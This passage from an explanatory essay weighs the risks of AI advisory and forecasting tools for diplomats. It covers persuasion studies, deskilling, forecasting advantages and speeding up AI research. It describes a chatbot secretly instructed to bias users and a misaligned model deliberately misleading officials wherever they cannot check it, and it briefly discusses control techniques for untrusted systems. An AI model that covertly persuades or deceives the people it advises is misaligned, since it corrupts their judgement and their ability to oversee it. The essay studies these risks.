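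This is more reassuring about general assistants than about advisers. Officials would consult a treaty adviser about the treaty, so a biased one would always have a chance to influence their views on it. Another experiment in the same study is closer to that case. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed to present social media favourably to some of them and even-handedly to the others. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

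AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found, in experiments with 14,779 British adults, that conversations with AI had sizable effects on behaviour such as signing real petitions. False beliefs may at least spread less readily than corrections. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, talking to an AI that debunked a conspiracy theory greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while talking to one that promoted the theory had little effect on the posts.

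### Losing the habit of judgement

People who rely on AI may stop exercising their own judgement. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then took it away without warning. On the last three problems, these people got 57% right, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. This comparison favoured the people who worked alone, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the AI helped weak participants avoid exclusion. A second experiment fixed this with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%).

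The loss was mostly among people who had asked the AI for answers outright. They later got 65% right, while those who had asked for hints got 76%, about the same as people without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked the AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. In both comparisons, people chose how to use the AI, so those who relied on it most may have differed in other ways.

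A 15-minute fractions exercise with no reward for correct answers is also weak evidence of how AI would affect a diplomat's skills over a career. The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from doctors who use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, and it is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. Working without AI, they found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. But Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures and found no significant loss of skill after the AI was removed. Neither study was randomised, and the AI had not helped the experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, so they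 may never have depended on it.

Losing a skill does little harm if the tool that replaces it is better and always available. But an agency can lose access to its model when it changes supplier, and officials need their own judgement to notice when the tool is wrong. They may also lose the habit of consulting one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect described in its title. In the Nvidia experiment, talking to colleagues improved executives' forecasts, while talking to ChatGPT did not. Tools that offer hints instead of answers might preserve more skill, if officials were willing to use them.

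### An advantage for a few

Forethought is also somewhat worried that whoever has the best forecasts could turn them into money or political power, and use that to stay ahead. For example, a small advantage can compound if a fund knows that each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, while the market price implies 60%. The fund's money grows fastest if it bets a quarter of it on each event in turn. After 100 such bets, it will typically have almost nine times as much as it started with.

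In practice, large bets would move the price. There is also no public evidence that anyone has such an advantage, since no system on ForecastBench reliably beat market prices. But a fund or government that had one would have good reason to keep it secret.

Publishing good tools early would spread the benefits, as cheap forecasting bots already do to some extent, but it would not make everyone equal. Forethought expects that once AI automates research, whoever has the most computing power will be able to build the best tools, so the public version could fall behind a private one. Wide access also helps people with bad aims. For example, an AI mediator that can help two governments agree on a treaty could also help two companies fix prices.

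### Speeding up AI itself

Work on these tools might hasten the dangers they are meant to help with. Forethought argued in 2025 that some tools, such as automated negotiators, are peripheral to AI research. Work on them could speed up that research by adding to the excitement and investment around AI, or slow it down by drawing talented people away, but the net effect is probably very small. The sums involved support this, since even the $10 million Coefficient Giving was prepared to spend is a two-thousandth of OpenAI's annual revenue at the end of 2025.

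This reply is weaker for the tools that are hardest to build. To build an excellent adviser on strategy, developers need a way to train good judgement where success is hard to measure. AI companies need much the same thing to automate research taste. Solving the problem for diplomacy might therefore bring automated AI research closer, in a way that building a secure channel for treaty negotiations would not.

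Forethought accepts that some applications have such side effects. It would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole came later. People who disagree about how dangerous faster AI is will reach different answers, and Forethought does not try to settle that disagreement.

### Would late tools be safer?

Waiting would avoid some of these harms. People wouldn't get locked in to mediocre early tools, officials would exercise their own judgement for longer, and better models would make fewer ordinary mistakes.

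But the remaining mistakes would be harder to catch. An analyst can check every source in a weak model's report on a treaty, but a later model might base its advice on thousands of simulated negotiations and an argument that no official can follow. Marchal and colleagues warn that AI agents working together may develop their own languages and standards, until people depend on the agents in fields that humans no longer understand.

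A more capable model might also mislead people on purpose. If it were misaligned, it would have the motive Cotra described for keeping people from thinking clearly, and Forethought adds that it could mislead them whenever they couldn't check its answers. Even if it forecast elections and grain prices honestly and accurately for years, officials could infer little from that record about whether to trust its advice on pausing AI development.

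Cotra is fairly optimistic that developers can get useful work out of early systems they don't fully trust by using control techniques, which limit and monitor what an AI can do. She doesn't extend that optimism to superintelligence. This difference is a reason to build the tools with the weakest models that are good enough, and therefore to build them sooner.

But launching a tool early does not remove the problem, because its developer can later replace the model inside it. A ministry that learned to trust a forecasting service in 2026 might still trust it in 2029, when the service ran on a far more capable model. Officials would then trust the new model because of the old one's record, and they might check it less carefully than they would an unfamiliar product.

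The ministry could insist on new tests after every change of model. It could also keep the old model and ask both the same questions, so that staff could investigate where the answers differed. This would help only while the old model was competent enough for its disagreement to be informative, and two models from one company might share faults.

New tests are practical for short-range forecasting, where evaluators can build a track record for each model within months. They are least practical for conceptual and philosophical questions, and Forethought fears that people will adopt tools for those questions too easily, before there is a good way to evaluate them. For such questions, it would be safer to start developing the tests early than to start developing the tools early.
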